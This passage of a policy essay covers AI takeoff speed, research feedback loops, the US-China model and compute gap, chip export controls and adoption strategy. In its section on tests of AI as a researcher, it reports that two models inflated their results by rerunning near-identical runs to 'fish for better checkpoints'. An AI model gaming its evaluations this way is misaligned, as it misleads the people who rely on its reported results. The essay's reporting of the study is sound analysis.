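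None of this shows who is right about the big milestones, because no long-range forecast has resolved yet. A good general forecasting record doesn't settle the question either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts who made predictions in 2022 did about equally well on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025.

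### How long policies take to work

In 2025 the policy researcher David Manheim and several critics debated whether chip policy could take effect fast enough to matter. Their estimates give a rough idea of the delays.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Designing a new AI chip | 1.5 to 2 years, or more than 3 with early planning |
| Building a chip factory (a *fab*) | 2 to 3 years in Taiwan, 4 to 5 in Arizona |
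| Restricting exports of AI chips | 1 to 2 years before it affects a rival's models |
| Restricting exports of chipmaking equipment | About 5 years before it affects a rival's models |

Data centers can be quicker to build than fabs. CSET (2025) reported in November that the US Department of Energy planned nine supercomputers with technology companies and expected some to start operating as soon as 2026. A project that still needs a site, a power connection and permits will usually take longer.

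The delay before foreign customers depend on a supplier is harder to estimate. A government has to design its export program, companies have to sign contracts and build capacity, and customers then have to build their software and working habits around the product. Switching becomes expensive only after that. The first step alone can take months. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department was still collecting comments on the design of its program to promote AI exports.

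### A worked example of benefits cut short

Suppose that an adoption program brings no benefit for two years and then pays off evenly from year 2 to year 10. Suppose also that in year *T*, between years 2 and 10, AI changes the world so much that the remaining benefits become worthless. The program will then have delivered (*T* − 2)/8 of the benefits it would otherwise have brought.

- A change in year 2 leaves 0%.
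- A change in year 5 leaves 3/8, or 37.5%.
- A change in year 15 leaves 100%, because the program has already finished.

Planning around the average date can overstate the program's expected benefits. If the three dates are equally likely, the average is year 7.3, by which point the program would have delivered about 67% of its benefits. But averaging the shares delivered by each of the three dates gives only about 46%. The figures differ because a change in year 15 raises the average date a lot but leaves no more benefits than a change in year 10 would.

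Current forecasts imply very different amounts of time for a program that starts in December 2026, assuming each milestone is the decisive change and arrives at the end of the predicted year.

| Forecast | Year taken | Share of benefits delivered |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 0% |
| Sentinel, superhuman AI | 2028 | 0% |
| Patel, superintelligence | 2030 | 25% |
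| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 25% chance by this date | 2039 | 100% |

The first three rows probably understate the benefits of adoption, because a Superhuman AI Researcher inside one laboratory would not immediately make foreign data centers or customer contracts worthless. If half of the later benefits survived, a change in year 5 would leave about 69% of the total instead of 37.5%. The example also leaves out the loss from falling behind at the frontier, which the earlier payoff table covers.

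The same arithmetic applies to frontier-first policies. A domestic fab that makes its first chips in year 5 contributes nothing before then. Short timelines therefore favor policies that take effect quickly, and some measures meant to strengthen a country at the frontier are among the slowest.

### Manheim's argument about chip production

Manheim used such delays to argue that chip production policy has little strategic value on either timeline. If takeoff is near, the outcome will depend on chips from fabs that already exist or are under construction, because new ones will come too late. If AI instead adds perhaps 1–5% to annual economic growth by 2030, the countries that use it most will gain the most, wherever the chips come from. Manheim compared AI chips to capital, which flows wherever it earns the highest return, and expected export bans to work more like a tax than a barrier. A country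 that expects long timelines should therefore concentrate on adoption.

Critics objected that "short" and "long" leave out most of the plausible range. One critic, who works on chip export policy, thought China was unlikely to catch up significantly in chip manufacturing before 2035, so export controls could matter a great deal if powerful AI arrived in the decade before then. The controls would not need to stop every chip, because a large advantage in compute matters even when both countries have equally good models, as Parrack also argues. The same critic argued that chip ownership and adoption are connected, because whoever controls the supply of chips influences whose AI other countries use.

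According to another reply, a buyer needs about 6 to 12 months to obtain and install chips, and another 6 to 18 months to train a model on them. Export controls on chips can therefore affect a rival's models within one to two years, and its capacity to run them before then. Controls on chipmaking equipment take longer because they first have to reduce the number or quality of chips the rival makes.

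Manheim accepted these estimates and agreed that the original contrast between short and long timelines was too simple. Manheim also conceded that export controls would probably matter and that chips are not ordinary commodities, partly because a buyer cannot fully verify that a chip is secure. But Manheim still doubted that policies to build more fabs would matter, and pointed out that equipment controls whose effects begin in 2030 are useless to anyone who expects takeoff by then. Manheim ended up undecided on the wider question, calling it "very much unclear".

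The critics probably had the stronger argument about export controls, but the newest forecasts weaken their case for new ones. They cited Kokotajlo's median of 2029 for superhuman coding, which left time for a chip restriction imposed in 2025 to work. A restriction imposed in December 2026 would affect a rival's new models between late 2027 and late 2028, around or after the AI Futures Project's date for a Superhuman AI Researcher. The controls in place since 2022 do not have this problem, and neither does cutting off a rival's rented access to working chips abroad, which takes effect as soon as the data center closes the account.

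A deliberate slowdown would give slower policies more time to work, but the AI Futures Project's dates assume no substantial slowdown. In late November Anthropic delayed training its next model and introduced a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement, according to a news report relayed by AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Two weeks would make little difference to any of the delays above, but a pause of a year or two would give new chip controls time to take effect.

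## Takeoff speed and whether a small lead grows

A forecast that AI will match the best human researchers in 2027 doesn't specify the takeoff speed, which is how fast AI improves once it does much of the research itself. AI could pass that point soon and keep improving at roughly its present rate, or pass it in twenty years and then improve more in a few months than in the decade before.

| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
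|---|---|---|
| AI takes over research soon | Frontier-first, because a small lead may become large before adoption programs pay off | Mostly adoption-first, because a small lead stays small and wide use has time to pay |
| AI takes over research late | Adoption-first for now, with a switch to frontier-first before takeoff | Adoption-first |

If takeoff comes late but is fast, a country can first get the full benefit of an adoption program, and the data centers it builds for customers can later be used for research. But the country has to notice that takeoff is approaching, and if a chip factory takes five years to build, construction has to start before the warning signs appear.

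### Fast progress in a laboratory and slow change outside it

Researchers disagree about what a fast takeoff is, and Sarma and colleagues contrast two definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, and calls minutes to days fast, months to years moderate, and decades to centuries slow. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls takeoff slow if economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one year, which would still be extremely rapid growth by historical standards.

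The two measures can diverge because companies need time to build a new laboratory capability into products and working routines, and it measurably changes productivity, jobs or military power only after that. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. Software can spread much faster than electric motors, so AI may not take as long.

AI could therefore improve very fast inside a company's laboratory while the economy hardly changes. Some analysts find this especially worrying, because outsiders would see little until the company released something. Ordinary economic statistics would also be a poor guide to strategy, because a government could see flat productivity and conclude that AI is a slow technology while a takeoff was under way in a laboratory.

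### How the research feedback loop works

An early form of the loop already exists. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's staff wrote their own code until 2023, then took short snippets from chatbots, and since 2025 have used agents that write and edit code. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that this has made individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive. He bases this on the company's report that contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI.

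A complete loop would have four steps:

1. AI proposes ideas, writes the code, runs the experiments and interprets the results.
2. The research yields better algorithms and training data, so the same compute does more useful AI work. This is a gain in *software efficiency*.
3. The laboratory puts the improved AI to work on research.
4. Research speeds up, unless good ideas are becoming harder to find faster than the AI workforce is growing.

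Whether the loop accelerates depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Doubling cumulative research effort makes the software four times as efficient if *r* is 2, but only about 1.6 times as efficient if *r* is 0.7.

Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips.

- To double efficiency, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the last.
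- After each doubling, the same chips do twice as much research.
- So each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the last.

If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. With *r* = 2 the factor is 0.71 and progress accelerates. With *r* = 0.7 it is 1.35 and progress fades. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the results are:

| | *r* = 2 | *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
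| Second doubling | 8.5 months | 16 months |
| Fifth doubling | 3 months | 39 months |
| All five doublings, a 32-fold gain | 2.8 years | 9.9 years |

With *r* = 2, the formula implies infinitely many doublings within 41 months. That is impossible, so *r* must fall at some point or growth must reach a physical limit.

If a rival follows exactly the same path six months later, with the same number of chips and without copying anything, the lead stays at six months but the gap in software efficiency changes.

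| Leader's software efficiency compared with the rival's | *r* = 2 | *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| After 12 months | 1.5 times | 1.4 times |
| After 36 months | 4.9 times | 1.2 times |

In this model, a small lead grows only if *r* is above 1. The frontier-first argument depends on that condition, which early automation of research does not guarantee.

### The objection that experiments need compute

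The model treats research effort as the only scarce input. But a researcher, human or AI, usually has to test an idea by training AI models, and that takes chips. If a project spends half its time thinking and coding and the other half waiting for training runs, infinitely fast AI labor would make it only twice as fast.

The strength of this objection depends on how well labor can replace compute. AI researchers might choose better experiments or learn more from small ones. If they can't, the additional researchers mostly wait for chips, and the loop stalls even when *r* looks high. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They found that labor and compute were substitutes in their baseline model, but that each was of little use without the other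 in a model that allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments. The result depends on which model is used, so the evidence leaves the objection open.

Estimating *r* itself is also hard. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If those gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or 5.5 doublings. Calculating *r* from this requires knowing how much cumulative research effort grew over the same years. If it grew 16-fold (four doublings), *r* would be about 1.4 and progress would accelerate. If it grew 256-fold (eight doublings), *r* would be about 0.7 and progress would fade. Research effort could be measured by the number of researchers, their pay or their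 compute, and each measure could give a different *r*.

More elaborate models have the same weakness. Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, which Sarma and colleagues review, suggests AI could go from slightly speeding up research to fully replacing researchers within a few years. But its results depend mostly on uncertain assumptions about how much research AI can automate and how quickly. Nine economists have since written a paper on whether the feedback could sustain itself. METR (2026) introduced the paper as a way to judge whether to expect acceleration.

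If compute is the bottleneck, takeoff will probably be slower, but chips become more valuable to the country that has them. A leader with more compute could run more experiments and pull ahead even without a runaway loop of AI improving AI. A compute bottleneck would therefore weaken the case for racing to automate research but strengthen the case for keeping chips at home.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

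The most striking evidence of acceleration comes from *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. A model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed loss as a shared measure for safety standards. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

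*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, compares the loss of 13 models on the same text from OpenAI's own code. It found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70. If the new rate of improvement lasts, going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about five months, compared with more than three years at the old rate.

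But the record does not show that AI caused the acceleration. The LessWrong commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining, applied a backlog of human discoveries and then used compute it already had. A company can work through such a backlog only once. The account fits the observation in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

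Measurement problems may also exaggerate the change. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact, which Don't Worry About the Vase describes as possible but unlikely. OpenAI acknowledges that its test dataset is small.

Loss also leaves out *reinforcement learning*, the later stage of training that rewards models for successful answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had similar losses, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) estimated that open-weight reasoning models with the same pretraining loss improved 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published Anthropic's loss curve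 in reply to Pachocki. He called loss an excellent research tool but warned that it leaves out reinforcement learning.

Two broader indices of capability do not show the 2026 break in OpenAI's loss data, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively attributes the discrepancy to differences in how well models use a long series of outputs, such as step-by-step reasoning. Epoch AI found faster progress after reasoning models appeared in 2024, by roughly two to three times on some measures, but a test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools showed no acceleration.

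In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist looks at each laboratory separately and finds that progress on Epoch AI's capability index roughly doubled in speed at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. If the second speedup had built on the first, the frontier should now be moving about four times as fast as before. Anthropic may instead have gained from reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did. This is a serious alternative to the view that the doubling METR found at Anthropic is the start of a feedback loop.

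A backlog or a new training method would produce a single jump to a faster but steady rate, while a loop with *r* above 1 should keep getting faster. Telling them apart will take results from more models. Even continuing acceleration would need careful interpretation. As METR (2026) notes, faster progress becomes visible only after the research has happened, and analysts still have to separate AI's contribution from human work and additional compute.

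### Tests of AI as an independent researcher

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an Epoch AI experiment that directly tested whether AI can carry out the whole research process. Two models each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training technique. The experiment compared their work with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its mistakes. Neither model had seen that technique or had internet access.

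GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after allowing for slower training, and it seems to have borrowed from existing methods. Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both inflated their results by repeating nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Newer models that had probably seen the human method still did not match it, which suggests that they have difficulty carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

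In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional GPU time for each question. The papers' original authors graded the results as they would conference submissions, giving one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

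The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although most of the study's collaborators had predicted they would get stuck on errors they could not fix. Their judgment was much worse. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticized the research design, the agents mostly added caveats.

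These are small studies of models that are no longer the newest. The graders in the Kirgis study knew that AI had written the papers and had their own preferred answers, though a second model and software setup failed in much the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much frontier progress depends on open-ended research. If most progress comes from improving measurable scores, which agents already do well, these failures matter less.

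The results still count against the strongest version of the loop, in which AI replaces researchers outright. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) fits them better. It compares an AI agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging fruit. The robot speeds up the harvest at first, but people still have to pick the higher fruit until someone builds a taller robot. Owen and Bye stress that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have, so agents that can do more of the research may arrive soon.

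### From fast takeoff to lasting national advantage

Even a fast takeoff would not automatically make one country dominant, because national capacity depends on the number of chips as well as how much work each chip can do. Suppose the leader reaches 4.9 times its rival's software efficiency, as in the example with *r* = 2, so each of its chips does 4.9 times as much work. If China had the lead but only a ninth of America's compute, the ratio Parrack uses, Chinese AI would do a little over half as much work as American AI. If the United States had the lead, American AI would do about 44 times as much work as Chinese AI. More work cannot always make up for lower quality, but a research lead is clearly worth more to the country that also has the chips to deploy it.

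The capability gap is also temporary. When the leader's progress finally slows, a rival six months behind reaches the same level six months later. To gain a lasting advantage, the leader must therefore use the gap to make a change that the rival cannot reverse.

Cyber operations are probably the quickest military use of AI, because they consist mostly of software. New drones or missile defenses need factories, testing and trained crews, and AI that designs a weapon in a day shortens only part of that process. Nuclear weapons are a bigger obstacle, because China can deter an attack without matching American AI, as long as enough of its missiles would survive. To overcome that deterrent, the United States would need AI that could find or disable nearly all of those missiles, and a president willing to rely on it without a realistic test.

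The leader would also have to keep its methods secret. Secrecy may be easiest inside a laboratory, since the data that would best reveal a takeoff, such as internal productivity figures, belong to the companies. Once a government uses a new capability in a conflict, it reveals that the capability exists. A laboratory that hides its progress from the Chinese government may also hide it from the US government, which then cannot plan for it. Openness also has benefits. Pachocki published OpenAI's losses, even though this helps competitors, because shared safety standards seemed more urgent.

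Rivals would respond, because a government that expects to be permanently dominated has reason to act early, by stealing model weights, sabotaging data centers, threatening Taiwan's chip factories or offering a deal. A takeoff lasting weeks would leave little time for any of this, but in the *r* = 2 example a 32-fold gain takes almost three years. Publicly declaring that the lead will be decisive also gives the rival a stronger reason to act before it becomes decisive.

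These conditions lower the probability to use in the earlier payoff table, where frontier-first needed about a 12% chance of the fast future to be the better choice. Suppose a government estimates a 40% chance of a fast takeoff soon, and a 25% chance that such a takeoff would give the leader a lasting advantage. If every other outcome has the same payoffs as the gradual future, the relevant probability is 10%, and adoption-first is slightly better. If the chance of a lasting advantage is 50% instead, the relevant probability is 20%, and frontier-first is better.

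The obstacles are related, so guessing a separate probability for each and multiplying them would be a mistake. AI that could find hidden missiles might also be good at protecting secrets and anticipating a rival's response. A lead can also be valuable without being decisive, for example if it lets a country find and fix flaws in its own software before an attacker can use them.

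## How quickly rivals catch up and models become commodities

The takeoff example assumed that the follower had as many chips as the leader and copied nothing. Real followers copy a lot and usually have fewer chips. How long a frontier lead lasts and how much the leader can earn from it depend on whether copying helps followers more than having fewer chips slows them down.

### Five routes to catch-up

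A follower can do its own research, testing ideas and training models until something works. It can repeat methods that other laboratories have published, or download an open-weight model and build on it. It can train its own model on a stronger model's outputs (*distillation*), which costs much less than discovering how to produce such outputs from scratch. It can also steal a model's weights.

Chip controls affect some of these routes much more than others.

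| Route | What the follower needs | Effect of chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| Own research | Skilled researchers, and chips for experiments and training | Strong |
| Published methods | Chips to train a model with the method | Moderate, because the knowledge is free but using it is not |
| Distillation | Access to the stronger model, and chips for training | Moderate, because training still takes chips but discovery does not |
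| Open weights | Chips to modify and run the model | None on the download, but they limit how many copies the follower can run |
| Theft of weights | A way past the leader's security, and chips to run the model | None on the theft, but they limit how many copies the follower can run |

To slow distillation, the leader has to control who uses its models and watch for customers who collect outputs in bulk. This complicates an adoption-first strategy, because every new foreign customer is also a possible channel for copying. Open-weight models do less to help China copy the United States, because the best ones are mostly Chinese.

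### How far behind Chinese and open-weight models are

Evaluators usually measure the lag by finding the most recent leading model that a follower's model can match, then counting the months between them. The table uses figures from Epoch AI, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* CAISI is the US government's AI testing center, and UK AISI is its British counterpart. The DeepSeek V4 Pro figure also comes from CAISI, as reported in The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

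| Comparison | Period | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models behind American ones | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro behind American models | Spring 2026 | About 8 months | The Decoder |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 behind American models | June 2026 | About 6 months | CAISI |
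| Both of these Chinese models, on cyber tasks only | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for open-weight models in 2025 | UK AISI |

The four-month figure depends on a lenient definition. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and treats an open-weight model as having caught up unless the closed model's score is statistically significantly higher. If the open-weight model has to score higher than the closed one, the average lag is six months. The capability gap averaged 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so 8 points is nearly seven months of progress.

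In July 2026 the lag briefly seemed to disappear. The Beijing company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which finished ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in one popular ranking and cost 40% less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests Moonshot chose, and beat the newer Claude Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up (Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*).

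Government testers soon found that Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models in one important field, cyberattacks. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models tried to exploit 41 known software flaws. K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

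The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weaker cyber skills. American developers block many requests for cyberattacks, so a company that trains on their models' outputs would find few examples of them to copy. But the testers published no evidence of how Moonshot trained K3, and a laboratory could also neglect cyber skills for ordinary commercial reasons.

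By December the overall gap had widened again. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reports that on December 8 no Chinese model was in the top ten on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, a gap of 18 points, up from 4 in January. Artificial Analysis has changed its test since January to give more weight to unpublished questions and complex tasks, which probably explains part of the increase. But in little more than a month after American companies released a series of new models, the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1.

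Because models arrive in bursts, measuring the gap in a single month can mislead. A measurement in July would have shown near parity, while one in December would have shown China falling far behind. A government should be wary of changing its strategy because of a single release.

### What the measurements miss

The measured gap between American and Chinese models depends heavily on the difficulty of the test, and percentages can make it look tiny. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put it at 2.7% (Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026)), and in October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) described a gap of about 3% as the lowest on record. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 95% to 99% on three sets of competition mathematics problems, about the same as the best American models. On an unpublished test of converting software from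 one programming language to another, it scored 42%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

Developers also have less opportunity to train for the questions on private tests. *How far behind are open models?* analyzes 17 tests and finds that open-weight models were about 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Most published figures for the lag are therefore probably too low.

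Evaluators also rarely see models that companies have not released. Suppose an American laboratory uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and a Chinese laboratory finishes and publishes an equal model four months after that release. The published lag is four months, but the real lag is seven. If the Chinese laboratory had instead finished its model three months before publishing it, the real lag would also be four months. A laboratory whose progress is accelerating may hold back its best models for longer, so the published lag could become less reliable when governments need it most.

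Tests of model quality also leave out how many copies a country can run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Storing them at one byte each, as CAISI did when it ran GLM-5.2, takes the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 chips. As Parrack's argument about compute implies, a country with fewer chips could match its rival's best model and still get much less work from its own.

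### Prices for the same capability

The price of a given capability can fall quickly. UK AISI compared the costs of pairs of models on cyber tasks that both models solved every time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28, about 45 times less. In another comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12.

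These figures use the developers' advertised prices, which may not cover their costs. Tasks that both models always solve are probably among the easier ones, so the savings may be smaller on harder work.

American companies have since cut prices too. In the December results that Huxiu reports, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at an average cost of $1.01 per task, while Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08. A model with a low price per word can still be expensive if it needs many more words to finish a task.

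Capability that is several months old seems to be turning into a commodity, while the newest capability is not. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier companies in the United States and dozens of strong laboratories in China. Customers who need only last year's capability can choose among many suppliers, but those who need the best model have very few. Anthropic's revenue of $11.6 billion in one quarter suggests that a lead of several months can still be worth a lot of money.

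### Commodity models, chips and clouds

If many companies offered near-equal models, competition would push the price of using a model toward the cost of running it, which is mostly compute. Lower prices would lead people to use AI more, which would raise demand for chips. A country could then lose its lead in models and still earn money and influence by supplying the chips and cloud services that run them.

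This makes China's open-weight strategy less favorable to China than it may appear. The German broadcaster DW reports that Chinese companies responded to the US chip restrictions by focusing on open models built on "good enough" technology. Free models reduce what American laboratories can charge. But as long as the best chips are American, part of the money customers save on models may go to Nvidia and American cloud companies.

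Chips could also become a commodity while one country still had much better models, if Huawei and others learned to make chips nearly as good as Nvidia's. Export controls would then do little to protect the lead. Low rents alone are weak evidence that chips have become a commodity. When rents on Nvidia chips fell in November 2026, there was a temporary surplus, and customers still had few equivalent chips to switch to.

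### An equation for the gap

A simple equation combines the leader's progress, the follower's own research and copying:

change in gap per month = leader's speed − follower's speed − copying rate × gap

A follower that is further behind has more to copy, so the model multiplies the copying rate by the gap. The gap stops changing when it equals the difference in speeds divided by the copying rate. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a more elaborate model of this kind, with illustrative numbers.

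Suppose the leader advances by 1 unit a month, the follower's own research adds 0.7, and copying closes 5% of the gap each month. The gap settles at 0.3 ÷ 0.05 = 6 units, or six months of the leader's progress. If a takeoff then raises the leader's speed to 5 units a month while nothing else changes, the gap grows toward 4.3 ÷ 0.05 = 86 units. The gap after *t* months is 86 − 80*e*^(−0.05*t*), or about 42 units after a year.

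| Change from the starting point | Gap it heads for | Gap after a year | Time lag after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | 6 months |
| Leader five times as fast | 86 | 42 | 8.4 months |
| Leader five times as fast, copying ten times as fast | 8.6 | 8.6 | 1.7 months |
| Leader and follower both five times as fast | 30 | 17 | 3.4 months |

A fast takeoff therefore gives the leader a much larger advantage only if copying and the follower's own research do not keep pace. If copying is ten times as fast, the leader's fivefold acceleration widens the gap by less than 3 units.

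The last column shows why measuring a lead in months can mislead. If both countries speed up fivefold, the time lag falls from 6 months to 3.4 within a year, but the capability gap almost triples because each month now contains five times as much progress. A government that sees the lag shrink during a takeoff could wrongly conclude that its lead no longer matters.

Copying might slow during a takeoff. A lab that keeps its best model to itself gives rivals no outputs to distill, and it has more reason to stop publishing its methods. But the follower's own AI could get better at working out how the leader's models were made. Theft does not fit the equation well, because stolen weights could close the gap in a day.

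The equation can also be used to compare policies. From the same starting point, halving the copying rate raises the gap from 6 to 12, and so does cutting the follower's own speed from 0.7 to 0.4. Better security and tighter limits on distillation can therefore protect a lead as well as chip controls can, without reducing chip exports. How much a real policy would change either number is unknown.

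### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Before November 2026, Chinese companies could get around limits on buying American chips by renting them in other countries. BIS had confirmed in May that exporters need a license to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiaries anywhere in the world, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But a data center owned by another company could buy the chips and rent them out. The November 19 rule was meant to close this gap. BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule.

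According to Morrison Foerster, exporters need a license if they know a data center will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of processing power (roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 200 of the newer GB300s). The limit applies to the combined total of data centers that work as one system, and it covers chips an operator first buys for other customers and later rents to Chinese ones. Data centers that were already above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions".

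The rule will probably hinder training more than everyday use. A large training run usually needs thousands of chips working closely together, which the limit forbids without a license. A company that only wants to serve customers could rent smaller groups of chips from many unconnected data centers. Enforcement is also uncertain. A ban on future exports would do little to deter an operator that needs no more American chips, and Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about existing data centers contestable.

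The rule is too new to have had a measurable effect on Chinese models. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave them up to nine months behind.

In the equation, the gap would rise from 6 to 13 if losing rented chips halved the speed of the follower's own research. The real effect could be smaller, because Chinese labs also have chips inside China, which the rental limit does not affect.

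### The compute gap and China's counterstrategy

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million. American chips are also more powerful on average. If each did about three times as much work as one of China's, the total American advantage would be close to the ninefold figure that Parrack uses. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips and most of the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so it probably understates how many chips those companies could use at the time.

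CSIS argues that national chip totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one laboratory to match the American frontier. It thought China could already build clusters of 100,000 chips, the size of the largest American training runs at the time, and might keep up as runs grew to between 300,000 and 500,000 chips. If a single model needs millions of chips by 2030, domestic, smuggled and weaker export chips together will no longer be enough. On this view, chip controls become more effective with time, so they are less useful to someone who expects a takeoff in 2027.

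China does not seem to have concentrated its chips in this way yet. Huxiu cites an estimate that OpenAI has compute equal to 1.8 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, more than 36 times as much as DeepSeek. The dozens of laboratories that make Chinese models cheap and hard to suppress also split the country's chips between them. Beijing could pool the chips, but it would probably have to weaken some of those laboratories.

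CSIS expects China's response to have four parts:

- **Reorganizing the government.** In 2023 China created a Communist Party commission to direct science and technology, and moved many duties out of an overloaded ministry.
- **Pooling compute.** A national network, begun in 2022, connects computing centers much as a grid connects power plants.
- **Secrecy.** China could hide large clusters among industrial sites that already use a lot of electricity. The United States might learn of a major advance only one or two years later.
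- **Different technology.** China could try new ways of making chips, train models across several data centers, or develop algorithms that need less compute.

Training across several sites would weaken both the November rule and the older controls, because separate groups of rented chips could then train one model together. Secrecy is harder to reconcile with what Chinese laboratories do now, since Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai publish the weights of leading models, which lets American evaluators test them within weeks.

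More efficient algorithms could help China most, but only if it kept them secret. American laboratories can copy published Chinese methods, and they have more chips to run them on. If China published a method that made every chip twice as productive, both countries' output would double and the ratio between them would stay the same.

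## How fast AI use spreads and what early adoption is worth

A lead of several months at the frontier adds little to a country's wealth if its firms need ten years to put each new capability to use. Supporters of adoption expect such a delay because they see AI as a *general-purpose technology*, like the steam engine, electricity and the computer. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) lists three defining features of such technologies: they keep improving, they have many different uses across many industries, and their benefits depend on changes in the technologies used with them. People also have to learn new skills and reorganize their work, so decades can pass between the invention and its largest effects.

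### Electricity in factories and armies

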